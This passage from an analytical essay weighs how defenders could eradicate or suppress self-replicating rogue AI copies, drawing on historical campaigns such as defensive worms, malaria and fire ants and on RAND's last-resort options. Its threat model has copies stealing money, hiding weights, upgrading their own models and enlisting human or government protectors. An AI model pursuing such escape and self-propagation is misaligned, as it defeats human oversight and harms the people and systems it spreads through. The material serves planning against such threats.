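Sheltering copies that are still spreading would be much riskier. A government might be tempted if the copies were stealing money or secrets from its enemies, since it could deny responsibility and wouldn't have to pay them. North Korea already funds itself partly by stealing cryptocurrency. But Russian hackers usually avoid Russian victims because they have to live in Russia, while AI copies would have no such reason to spare the country that sheltered them. They might break into its networks, and foreign governments might treat their attacks as its own. A government that understood these risks would probably prefer a stored copy to copies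 that were still spreading. A government that thinks it can control the copies, or doubts they are dangerous, may be the greater danger.

People who hope for cooperation often point to smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate during some of the worst years of the Cold War. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the campaign in 1958. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* holds that eradicating infectious diseases is unquestionably in everyone's interest.

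Smallpox was an unusually easy case for cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had both already eliminated it at home, and neither gained anything from its presence in India or Africa. They also had almost twenty years, whereas the officials in RAND's exercise had a week. Even so, the Soviet Union kept the virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that it had produced smallpox by the tonne. Eradication had made the virus a better weapon, because other countries had stopped vaccinating.

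Smallpox eradication therefore suggests that rival governments could work together to shut down loose copies that threaten them both, but it gives little reason to expect them to delete the weights, which a government could hide on a pocket-sized disk.

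## Emergency tools: self-spreading cures, hunter programs and network shutdown

If defenders can't get every government and household to cooperate, they could use tools that don't need cooperation. A self-spreading program could clean infected computers without asking their owners, and shutting down the internet would cut off every AI copy at once. People have released self-spreading cures against worms, rabbits and beetles, with mixed and sometimes disastrous results, but nobody has tried the more drastic tools.

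### Worms that delete other worms

The first self-spreading cure, Reaper, dates from the early 1970s. It found and deleted copies of Creeper, a program that Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 at the American company BBN to show that software could move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote both Reaper and the version of Creeper that could copy itself. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, he explains that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, and that their operators had agreed to install the software both programs used to travel. Reaper had no obvious way to detect when all the copies were gone, but with so few machines it could keep a list and visit them all. Tomlinson doubted that a modern Reaper would be practical, though he had considered the question only briefly.

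On 18 August 2003, someone released the Welchia worm, also called Nachi, without anyone's permission. It targeted Blaster, a worm that had appeared on 11 August and infected more than 100,000 Windows computers within a week. Welchia broke in through the flaw that Blaster used, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, reports that it could also get in through a second flaw, so it could still infect computers that had already been patched against Blaster.

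Welchia looked for new victims by sending short messages to see which addresses answered, and thousands of machines doing this at once overwhelmed networks. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy computers. Blaster had not harmed that network, because the Navy's antivirus software recognised it. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch and planned to install it that week. Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to check in by hand, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, and Welchia also disrupted Kentucky computers that handled food stamps and child support.

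Lecture slides from ICIR (2005), a research centre in Berkeley, attribute most of the infections in the Blaster outbreak to Welchia, so the cure infected more machines than Blaster itself. Welchia removed Blaster from many machines but sometimes failed to install the patch. A year later, researchers could still detect Blaster on some 90,000 small networks. The security researcher Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

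Welchia's built-in expiry date worked well. The worm was programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004, or after 120 days if that came sooner. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Van Dussen (2004), a network engineer, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of infected machines by then, and that the worm removed itself from the rest as they restarted. If that one estimate is right, the expiry date removed at least twice as many infections as five months of human effort. The next version, written to remove the worm Mydoom.A, was less useful because it appeared on 12 February 2004, the day Mydoom.A was due to stop spreading anyway (Virus Bulletin, *More core wars*, 2004).

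Hajime, a quieter attempt that appeared in October 2016, infected the same kinds of cameras and routers as Mirai, closed some of the openings Mirai used, and carried no attack tools. University of Maryland researchers found that it peaked at more than 95,000 active devices, but nobody knows how many Mirai infections it prevented. The protection lasted only until a device restarted, after which any worm could get in again. Owners also had to trust an anonymous operator who could have sent attack tools to the whole network at any time.

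BrickerBot's author, known as Janit0r, destroyed vulnerable devices so that botnets could not use them. F5's *BrickerBot* dates the start of this project, which Janit0r called "Internet Chemotherapy", to November 2016. The program overwrote a device's storage with random data, and Janit0r claimed to have disabled over 10 million devices (Bleeping Computer, *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*). In July 2017, BrickerBot hit modems supplied by the Indian telephone company BSNL and left thousands of customers offline. Loeb (2017) cites a newspaper report that the modems were still vulnerable after BSNL reset them, even with new passwords.

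BrickerBot may have helped for a while, since a destroyed camera cannot join a botnet. But the camera's owner may replace it with the same model, and Mirai's descendants are still in use. *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) reports that Janit0r suggested reducing attacks may have made manufacturers complacent.

### Myxoma virus and cane toads

In 1950 Australian scientists released myxoma virus, which causes a mild disease in some South American rabbits but is deadly to European ones. The first trials seemed to fail, but that summer mosquitoes carried the virus along the rivers of south-eastern Australia. It killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and within two years Australia's rabbit population had fallen from perhaps 600 million to 100 million.

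The virus soon became less deadly. A rabbit that took weeks to die gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus than one that died in days, so milder strains spread better. Within a few years, most strains in the wild killed between 70 and 95 per cent of ordinary rabbits. Meanwhile, the rabbits were becoming resistant. Scientists at Lake Urana, in New South Wales, repeatedly caught young rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with the same strain. It killed 90 per cent of them at first, but only 26 per cent after the population had been through seven epidemics.

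People also lost control of where the virus went. In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, wanted to clear his walled estate of rabbits and infected two of them. The virus got out, killed most of the rabbits in France within a few years and crossed into Britain and Spain, where the Iberian lynx depends on rabbits for food. In 1995 a second rabbit virus escaped from an Australian island where scientists were still testing whether it was safe to release.

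The cane toad did not even control the pest it was brought in to eat. In 1935 Australian sugar growers imported about 100 toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging their cane. The adult beetles mostly stayed high on the stalks, out of reach, and the grubs were underground. The toads found plenty of other food and now number perhaps 200 million. Their poison kills native animals that try to eat them, including quolls, cat-sized marsupials. Toads at the invasion front have evolved longer legs, and the front now advances about five times as fast as in the first decades.

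A self-spreading cure for AI copies could change in a similar way if it could rewrite itself. Versions that copied themselves more and did less to remove their target would tend to become more common, as the milder myxoma strains did. The sterile flies used against screwworm can't evolve this way because they leave no offspring, and a program with a fixed expiry date, like Welchia, has much less time to change.

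### Hunter programs

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts: self-spreading AI, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons in space. Vermeer assumes a worldwide AI that threatens human survival or the American government, and looks only at tools that the United States could use quickly, alone and everywhere.

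The paper describes two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into the machines running the rogue AI and delete it. In principle, either could reach any machine that the rogue AI could.

Vermin would leave the copies in place and slow down everyone else's work too, as Welchia did by accident. They would also be hard to remove afterwards. Vermeer would like them to have a kill switch but points out that the rogue AI might find and use it.

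A hunter would do less collateral damage if it worked, but Vermeer sees a possible contradiction between making it independent enough to beat an adaptable opponent and keeping it under human control. The hunter would also be locked out of a machine if the rogue AI fixed the flaw it had used to enter, as Welchia did.

The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. How much this would help depends on how fast the two programs spread and how late the hunter is released. If both populations double every five days and defenders release the hunter ten days late, the rogue AI is two doublings ahead, and the hunter can match it by starting on four machines instead of one. If both double every hour and the hunter is a day late, it would need to start on nearly 17 million machines.

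Vermeer judges AI tools more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. They are somewhat less speculative now that the Toronto worm has shown that a small model can break into different kinds of machines and install itself. But nobody has shown that one AI program can remove another that resists removal. The safest place to try would be a network with a single owner, who could authorise the hunter program and switch everything off if it went wrong.

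### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop copies from reaching new machines and coordinating with one another. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt one.

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | The largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so other networks no longer know where to send data | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together |
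| Disable the domain name system | The 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them American, shut them down, so computers can no longer look up names | Stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Crews unplug or destroy the places where networks meet | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites |

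A single country can sometimes do the first of these. On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government had the country's main internet providers withdraw their routes, and about nine-tenths of Egypt's networks disappeared from the internet within an hour. They stayed offline for five days. But Egypt had only a few important providers, and the government could give them orders.

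Vermeer thinks cutting every physical connection is impossible. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but a slow connection might be enough for an AI that only had to send instructions. The shutdown would also harm banking, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run power and water supplies.

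None of the three methods would remove any copies, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet, which could cancel out the benefit of a shutdown. In the earlier worked example, defenders who removed copies at a rate of 0.2 a day needed 188 days to get from 100,000 copies down to one. If a shutdown stopped all copying and the defenders kept working at the same rate, they would need 58 days. But they could no longer send patches, deletion commands or warnings over the network. If that cut their removal rate to 0.05 a day, they would need 230 days, longer than with the internet on.

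In this example, a shutdown saves time only if defenders can keep up at least 30% of their usual removal rate. A shutdown would make more sense if the population were already growing despite their efforts, because stopping the growth might then be the only way to make the population shrink.

Vermeer suggests using the tools in layers, beginning with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and keeping nuclear weapons for last. The AI tools should come before the internet restrictions because hunter programs need the network to reach their targets.

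### Nuclear explosions in space

Detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground would be an attempt to wreck the computers and power supplies that the rogue AI depends on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces a high voltage in wires and other conductors. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy the electronics attached to it.

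The pulse is that strong only over a limited area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

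Buildings would weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and Vermeer thinks the design of large data centres might protect them especially well. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more energy. The weapons might therefore black out cities while leaving many of the AI's computers intact, and a disconnected drive holding the weights would probably survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

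Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those data centres instead.

### Smaller measures

Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power because the paper is about tools with global reach, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to local measures. The table compares the costs of two local measures with those of the more drastic measures. It assumes 15 million AI chips that rent for $2 an hour each, and a world economy that produces about $320 billion a day.

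| Measure | Further assumption | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the most suspicious 1 per cent of AI chips for a day | Defenders can pick them out | $7 million |
| Destroy two million infected television boxes | Each costs $55 to replace | $110 million |
| Switch off every AI chip for a day | None | $720 million |
| Shut down the internet for 58 days | This stops a tenth of the world's output | $1.9 trillion |
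| Set off 150 nuclear weapons in space | No useful estimate | Long blackouts, possibly nuclear war |

These figures leave out much, especially what customers would lose if the services they rely on stopped. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted Snapchat, Signal and several British banks for much of the day, although nobody had switched off any chips.

The costs still differ enough to help in choosing between measures. METR's scenario implied that AI copies might steal about $145 million a year through email fraud. Switching off the suspicious 1 per cent of AI chips for a day would be well worth it to stop that, but switching off all of them would cost as much as five years of the fraud. A measure that might fail has to prevent even more harm to be worthwhile. If an internet shutdown had a one in ten chance of succeeding, only a threat to a large part of civilisation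 would justify it, because it would have to prevent at least $19 trillion of damage, about a sixth of what the world produces in a year.

Closing cloud accounts is also easy to reverse. A company that suspends an innocent customer can restore the account in minutes, whereas some of BrickerBot's victims had to buy new equipment, and the toads introduced to Australia are still there. But closing accounts works only against copies that depend on a cloud company.

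Cloud companies can act fastest, because their contracts generally let them suspend a customer who endangers others. Governments would need legal powers that few of them have tested. American law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it long predates the internet, and lawyers disagree about whether it would apply. A British minister can have the regulator, Ofcom, order a provider to suspend its service to protect public safety. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator have large new data centres disconnected in a power shortage. The law doesn't mention rogue AI, but it means that some of the equipment for cutting off those data centres will exist.

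RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare containment measures they can use quickly, and that developers and governments coordinate better. Vermeer also argues that planning with other countries in advance would make local responses possible and reduce the temptation to act alone.

Self-spreading cures raise a harder question of authority because they enter property without the owners' consent. Courts have authorised police to delete particular programs within one country, but a worm would also spread to other countries. Australia faced a similar dispute over living cures around 1980, when farmers wanted to release insects against a weed that poisons livestock. Beekeepers, whose bees fed on the weed, went to court to stop the release. Parliament responded with the Biological Control Act 1984, which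 allows a public inquiry into a proposed release and protects an approved one from lawsuits.

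## When eradication is given up for permanent suppression

When an eradication campaign stalls before it has eliminated the whole population, its funders have to decide whether to keep trying or to pay for suppression indefinitely. Suppression usually costs less each year than an eradication attempt, but the population can grow back whenever money or attention runs out.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose suppression costs S a year, including the harm that the remaining population still does. At a discount rate of r, paying S every year forever is equivalent to paying S/r today. If an eradication attempt costs E and has a probability p of succeeding, it is worth making when

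p × S/r > E

For example, permanent suppression at $20 million a year is equivalent to spending $400 million today, at a discount rate of 5 per cent. An eradication attempt that costs $150 million is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the chance would have to be above 75 per cent, because distant savings count for less.

People rarely stop spending altogether after an eradication succeeds. South Georgia, for instance, still pays for dogs to inspect ships. If guarding against a return costs $8 million a year, success saves only $12 million a year, which is worth $240 million today, and the attempt needs a 62.5 per cent chance of success to break even. Guarding against a return could cost a lot with AI copies, since people would have to watch for new ones as long as anyone held the weights.

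A failed eradication attempt can also leave people worse off than no attempt. If failure does a further $50 million of damage, the required chance of success in the example rises to 69 per cent. The first global attempt to eradicate malaria did this kind of damage in several countries.

### Malaria, 1955–1969

WHO's Global Malaria Eradication Programme relied almost entirely on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT. Mosquitoes rest on walls after feeding, and DDT kept killing them for six months or more, whereas earlier insecticides had to be sprayed every week.

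Mathematics supported spraying because the malaria parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for ten days or more before the mosquito can infect anyone. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, 35 per cent live another ten days, but if 70 per cent survive each day, fewer than 3 per cent do. A spray that shortens mosquitoes' lives this much cuts transmission by more than 90 per cent, while halving the number of mosquitoes only halves it.

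The plan for eradicating malaria worldwide was to spray every house for four or five years, until the infections people already carried had died out, and then spend three years looking for remaining cases. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the campaign dropped older measures such as draining marshes. International money went only to countries that adopted the eradication plan, and a UNICEF official called control "a primitive technique".

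In 1955, 1.8 billion people lived in areas with malaria. By 1969, transmission had ended in areas that were home to about 700 million of them. Most of these areas already had good control programmes. The eradication campaign did little in tropical Africa, where malaria was worst, because nobody knew how to make it work there.

Meanwhile, mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, as WHO had feared, and some in southern Mexico avoided the sprayed walls. By 1960 researchers had confirmed that the parasite was also resistant to chloroquine, the campaign's main drug. In 1963 the United States, which had provided more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing.

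Sri Lanka had been the malaria eradication campaign's model country, with only 17 recorded cases in 1963. Over the next few years, its surveillance system failed to trigger a response as the figures worsened, and an epidemic in 1968 and 1969 infected more than half a million people. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries would have to settle for control for the time being, but kept eradication as the ultimate goal.

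Returning to control was hard. UNICEF and other donors moved their money to general health programmes. The campaign had turned malaria scientists into managers of spraying teams and had discouraged research, since people expected the disease to disappear. Many people had also lost their immunity while protected, a danger that critics had raised in 1955. Severe epidemics followed in the 1970s, and India's recorded cases rose from about 50,000 in 1961 to more than six million in 1976.

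The campaign still did a great deal of good, and the places that stayed free of malaria have benefited ever since. Settling for control also did not rule out elimination later, as in Sri Lanka, which WHO certified free of malaria in 2016.

### Sea lampreys in the Great Lakes

The sea lamprey is an eel-like fish that attaches to other fish and feeds on their blood. It spread through the Great Lakes via shipping canals and had helped destroy the lake trout fishery by the 1950s. Its larvae spend several years buried in stream beds before they move into the lakes. American and Canadian crews therefore poison some infested streams each year and return to each stream every few years. The poison kills the larvae at doses most other fish survive.

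Control has cut the amount of fish that sea lampreys kill by about 90 per cent, from 103 million pounds a year to less than 10 million, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Sea lamprey numbers declining in Lakes Michigan, Ontario, report shows*. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that control costs around $20 million a year, to protect a fishery worth $7 billion. Some larvae survive every treatment, and a single female lays tens of thousands of eggs, so nobody expects the work to end.

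Sea lamprey numbers rose after the pandemic interrupted control. According to Ontario Out of Doors, crews carried out about 33 per cent of normal treatments in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2021, missing nearly a full year's work in total. The effect took time to appear because the surviving larvae had to mature. In 2024 the number of adults caught was 8,619 (23 per cent) above the pre-pandemic average of 38,167, according to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission. By 2025, after crews had resumed full treatment, it had fallen to 37,800, although numbers in Lake Superior were still rising, according to Outdoor News' *Report shows invasive sea lamprey abundance returning to pre-pandemic levels*.

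The harm to fish is harder to measure. *Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic corresponds to rapid increase* (Marcy-Quay, Lewandoski and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between the cutback and wounds on lake trout across the lakes. But in Lake Ontario, where the disruption was greatest, wounds across several species increased.

Officials caused an earlier rebound by cutting their use of the main poison by 36 per cent during the 1990s, partly because of its cost and public worries about pesticides. They hoped that other methods would make up the difference, but *Advances in the use of lampricides to control sea lampreys* reports that lamprey numbers rose throughout the lakes.

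Lampreys breed slowly enough for control crews to recover from a bad year or two, but a population of AI copies that doubled every five days would grow sevenfold if defenders stopped work for two weeks.

### Fire ants in America and Australia

The red imported fire ant, a stinging species from South America, was already established in the southern United States when Congress voted $2.4 million for a campaign against it in 1957. *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* (Drees and Gold, 2003) describes how the programme began with insecticides that also harmed wildlife. From 1962 it used Mirex, a slow poison mixed with soybean oil on grains of corn. Aircraft and ground crews spread this bait over about 47 million acres (19 million hectares), and because they treated much of that land more than once, the treatments added up to 140 million acres.

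The Environmental Protection Agency cancelled the pesticide Mirex in 1977 after a report that it might cause cancer, and by the mid-1980s officials had given up on eradicating fire ants. The ant specialist E. O. Wilson called the Mirex campaign the "Vietnam of entomology". Nautilus reports that it cost close to $200 million and that the ants nearly doubled their range during it.

The poison killed fire ants well enough, but according to the University of Tennessee they came back because newly mated queens can fly in on the wind or ride in on trucks. Americans now treat the places where the ants cause problems, usually by spreading bait and then poisoning individual mounds. The ants return if the treatment stops. Scientists have also released South American flies that lay their eggs in the ants. The flies kill only 1 to 3 per cent of a colony, but ants under attack spend less time looking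 for food. Fire ants cost the United States a total of $6 billion a year, according to Nautilus.

Australia is still trying to eradicate the same ant species, which inspectors found in Brisbane in 2001. Governments had spent A$367 million by 2017 and then committed another A$411 million, with a target of 2032. The engineering firm GHD reviewed the programme for the Queensland government in *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) and rated it "Amber", meaning that success looks feasible but there are significant problems. Treatment was behind target, and funding after 2027 was uncertain. The rating is weak evidence that the ants can be eradicated, because GHD was instructed not to assess whether eradication is technically possible.

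The ants have also appeared in new places. The Queenslander's *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility* (2026) reports that authorities restricted high-risk materials for kilometres around a logistics centre after ants were found there in October. Its *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026) reports that in November authorities found that an infestation in western Sydney was larger than they had thought and came from a colony with several queens. Such colonies do not defend territories against one another, so they can reach 500 mounds a hectare, compared with 50 to 75 for ordinary colonies.

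The cost comparison still favours trying to eradicate fire ants from Australia. The Invasive Species Council, a campaign group, estimates that meeting the 2032 target would take A$200–300 million a year (cited in Professional Pest Manager's *Independent Review into Fire Ant Eradication Program*), or A$1.8 billion over six years at the higher figure. Watson and Campbell (2026), in *Red Imported Fire Ants and Australian households*, estimate that ants throughout the country would cost households A$1.08 billion a year. Even if those costs began only after 20 years, they would be worth about A$8 billion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The attempt would therefore be worthwhile with a 22 per cent chance of success.

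That calculation favours eradication because it compares it with doing nothing. Suppression would also prevent some of the A$1.08 billion in damage, though it would cost money too. Pianta (2026), in *Australia is finally beating fire ants*, written for the Invasive Species Council, argues that the country is closer to success than ever. The Point's *Australia has already run the experiment of underfunding fire ant eradication* (2026) blames earlier failures on too little money. The American campaign suggests that money is not enough once the ants are widespread, but Australia's infestation is much smaller. It affects more than 800,000 hectares (Queensland Government, 2026), while the American one covered more than 320 million acres (130 million hectares), according to the US agriculture department's research service (USDA-ARS, 2010).

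Australia has avoided one of the malaria campaign's mistakes by continuing to suppress the ants while it tries to eradicate them. A Queensland taskforce reduces their numbers in the worst areas, and a separate group plans how to switch to containment or long-term management if eradication stops being feasible. But GHD found that the conditions for switching needed to be clearer.

### Malware as a permanent expense

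Nobody is trying to eradicate malware as a whole. Software companies issue patches every month, email services filter out infected attachments, and police take down botnets whose operators may build new ones. Most people can use a computer safely enough because this work is ongoing.

Permanent suppression is expensive. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. That figure covers much besides malware, such as protection against dishonest employees, but excludes victims' losses from successful attacks.

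Nearly all of this spending would continue without AI copies, which lowers both the extra cost of suppressing them and the saving from eradicating them. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the threat is less novel than it seems.

When Anthropic published its television-box experiments in October 2026, its advice was both to harden systems against replicators and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

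This advice is sensible as long as nobody uses it to justify ignoring the first few copies. California got rid of its invasive seaweed because officials acted within weeks instead of assuming it was there to stay. But hardening systems helps whether or not eradication succeeds, so it avoids the malaria programme's mistake of giving up ordinary protection to pursue a goal it might not reach.

### Whether suppression would hold

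New releases could keep a population of AI copies going even if defenders removed copies faster than they multiplied. Suppose people release s new copies a day, existing copies multiply at a rate g, and defenders remove them at a higher rate d. The population then settles at

s / (d − g)

With ten releases a day, a removal rate of 0.2 a day and a growth rate of 0.139, the population would settle at about 164 copies. If the growth rate rose by about a third, to 0.19, the population would settle at 1,000. If the growth rate rose by another 5 per cent, to 0.2, it would equal the removal rate, and the population would grow until it ran out of machines. Suppression could therefore look satisfactory until shortly before it failed.

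The case for stability is strongest if copies remain weak and poor. A copy's weights don't improve by themselves, while defenders can keep moving to better models. Defenders can also download and study any open-weight model that the copies use. Copies on cheap devices would think slowly, and those that tried to earn money honestly might barely cover their costs. Under these conditions, they might become another background nuisance like Conficker, which has lingered since 2008.

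Removal might even favour harmless copies, since defenders would find the most disruptive ones first. Something like this happened with WannaCry, whose surviving versions mostly could not encrypt files. But a quiet AI copy would not necessarily be harmless, since it might be saving money or waiting for better hardware.

The case against stability is that copies could replace their own models. Each time a company released a better open-weight model, copies could download it and give it their instructions and notes. The population would then improve along with the industry, and only copies that failed to update would have old weights. Defenders would have better models too, but they could not use them to patch a television box whose maker had stopped issuing updates.

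Copies could spend the money they earned on growth, and then earn more. A copy that earned more than its running costs could rent a second server, and a population with savings could pay people to open accounts or move equipment. Human allies would be especially useful because they could restart the population after a successful clean-up. Some might be criminals sharing the profits, and others might be governments or people who thought the copies deserved protection.

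Defenders tend to lose support when they succeed. The United States stopped paying for malaria eradication while it seemed to be going well, and officials cut lamprey treatment after decades of good results. Suppression has to work every year, and if it had a 2 per cent chance of failing in any given year, it would have a 45 per cent chance of failing within 30 years.

For a dangerous model, this risk could matter more than the annual cost of suppression. In the earlier example, suppose the suppressed population had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of breaking out and doing $100 billion of damage. That would add $100 million a year to the expected cost of suppression, and an eradication attempt would need only a 9 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 69 per cent. The required chance would be higher if someone could restart the model from a stored file, because eradication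 would then remove only part of the risk.

### Signs of failure

The number of copies alone would be a poor warning, because it would rise slowly at first and defenders would miss some copies. Defenders would learn more from how long a local outbreak takes to clear. In the example with ten releases a day, the extra copies from an outbreak would take about 11 days to halve at a growth rate of 0.139, but 69 days at 0.19. Defenders could also learn a lot from the machines they seized.

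| What to measure | If suppression is holding | If it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear an outbreak | Steady or falling | Rising, with the same effort |
| Models on seized machines | Old ones, or ones that people installed | Newer ones that the copies installed themselves |
| Where copies run | Mostly neglected devices | Increasingly on servers they pay for |
| Copies' finances | They earn less than they cost to run | They have savings and pay people |
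| Help from people | Occasional releases by individuals | Organised groups or governments that shelter copies |
| Cost of removing each copy | Steady or falling | Rising every year |

Some of these signs would be ambiguous. For example, the cost of removing each copy also rises when a campaign is close to success, as it did with Guinea worm, so defenders would have to consider that cost together with the number of new infections. Copies that upgraded themselves would be the clearest reason to worry, because defenders could no longer count on the copies becoming outdated.

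Defenders would also have to act on the signs. Sri Lanka's health officials had about four years of worsening figures before the 1968 epidemic. If AI copies doubled in days, defenders would have far less time, so they would need to agree in advance which figures would trigger a larger effort and who would pay for it.
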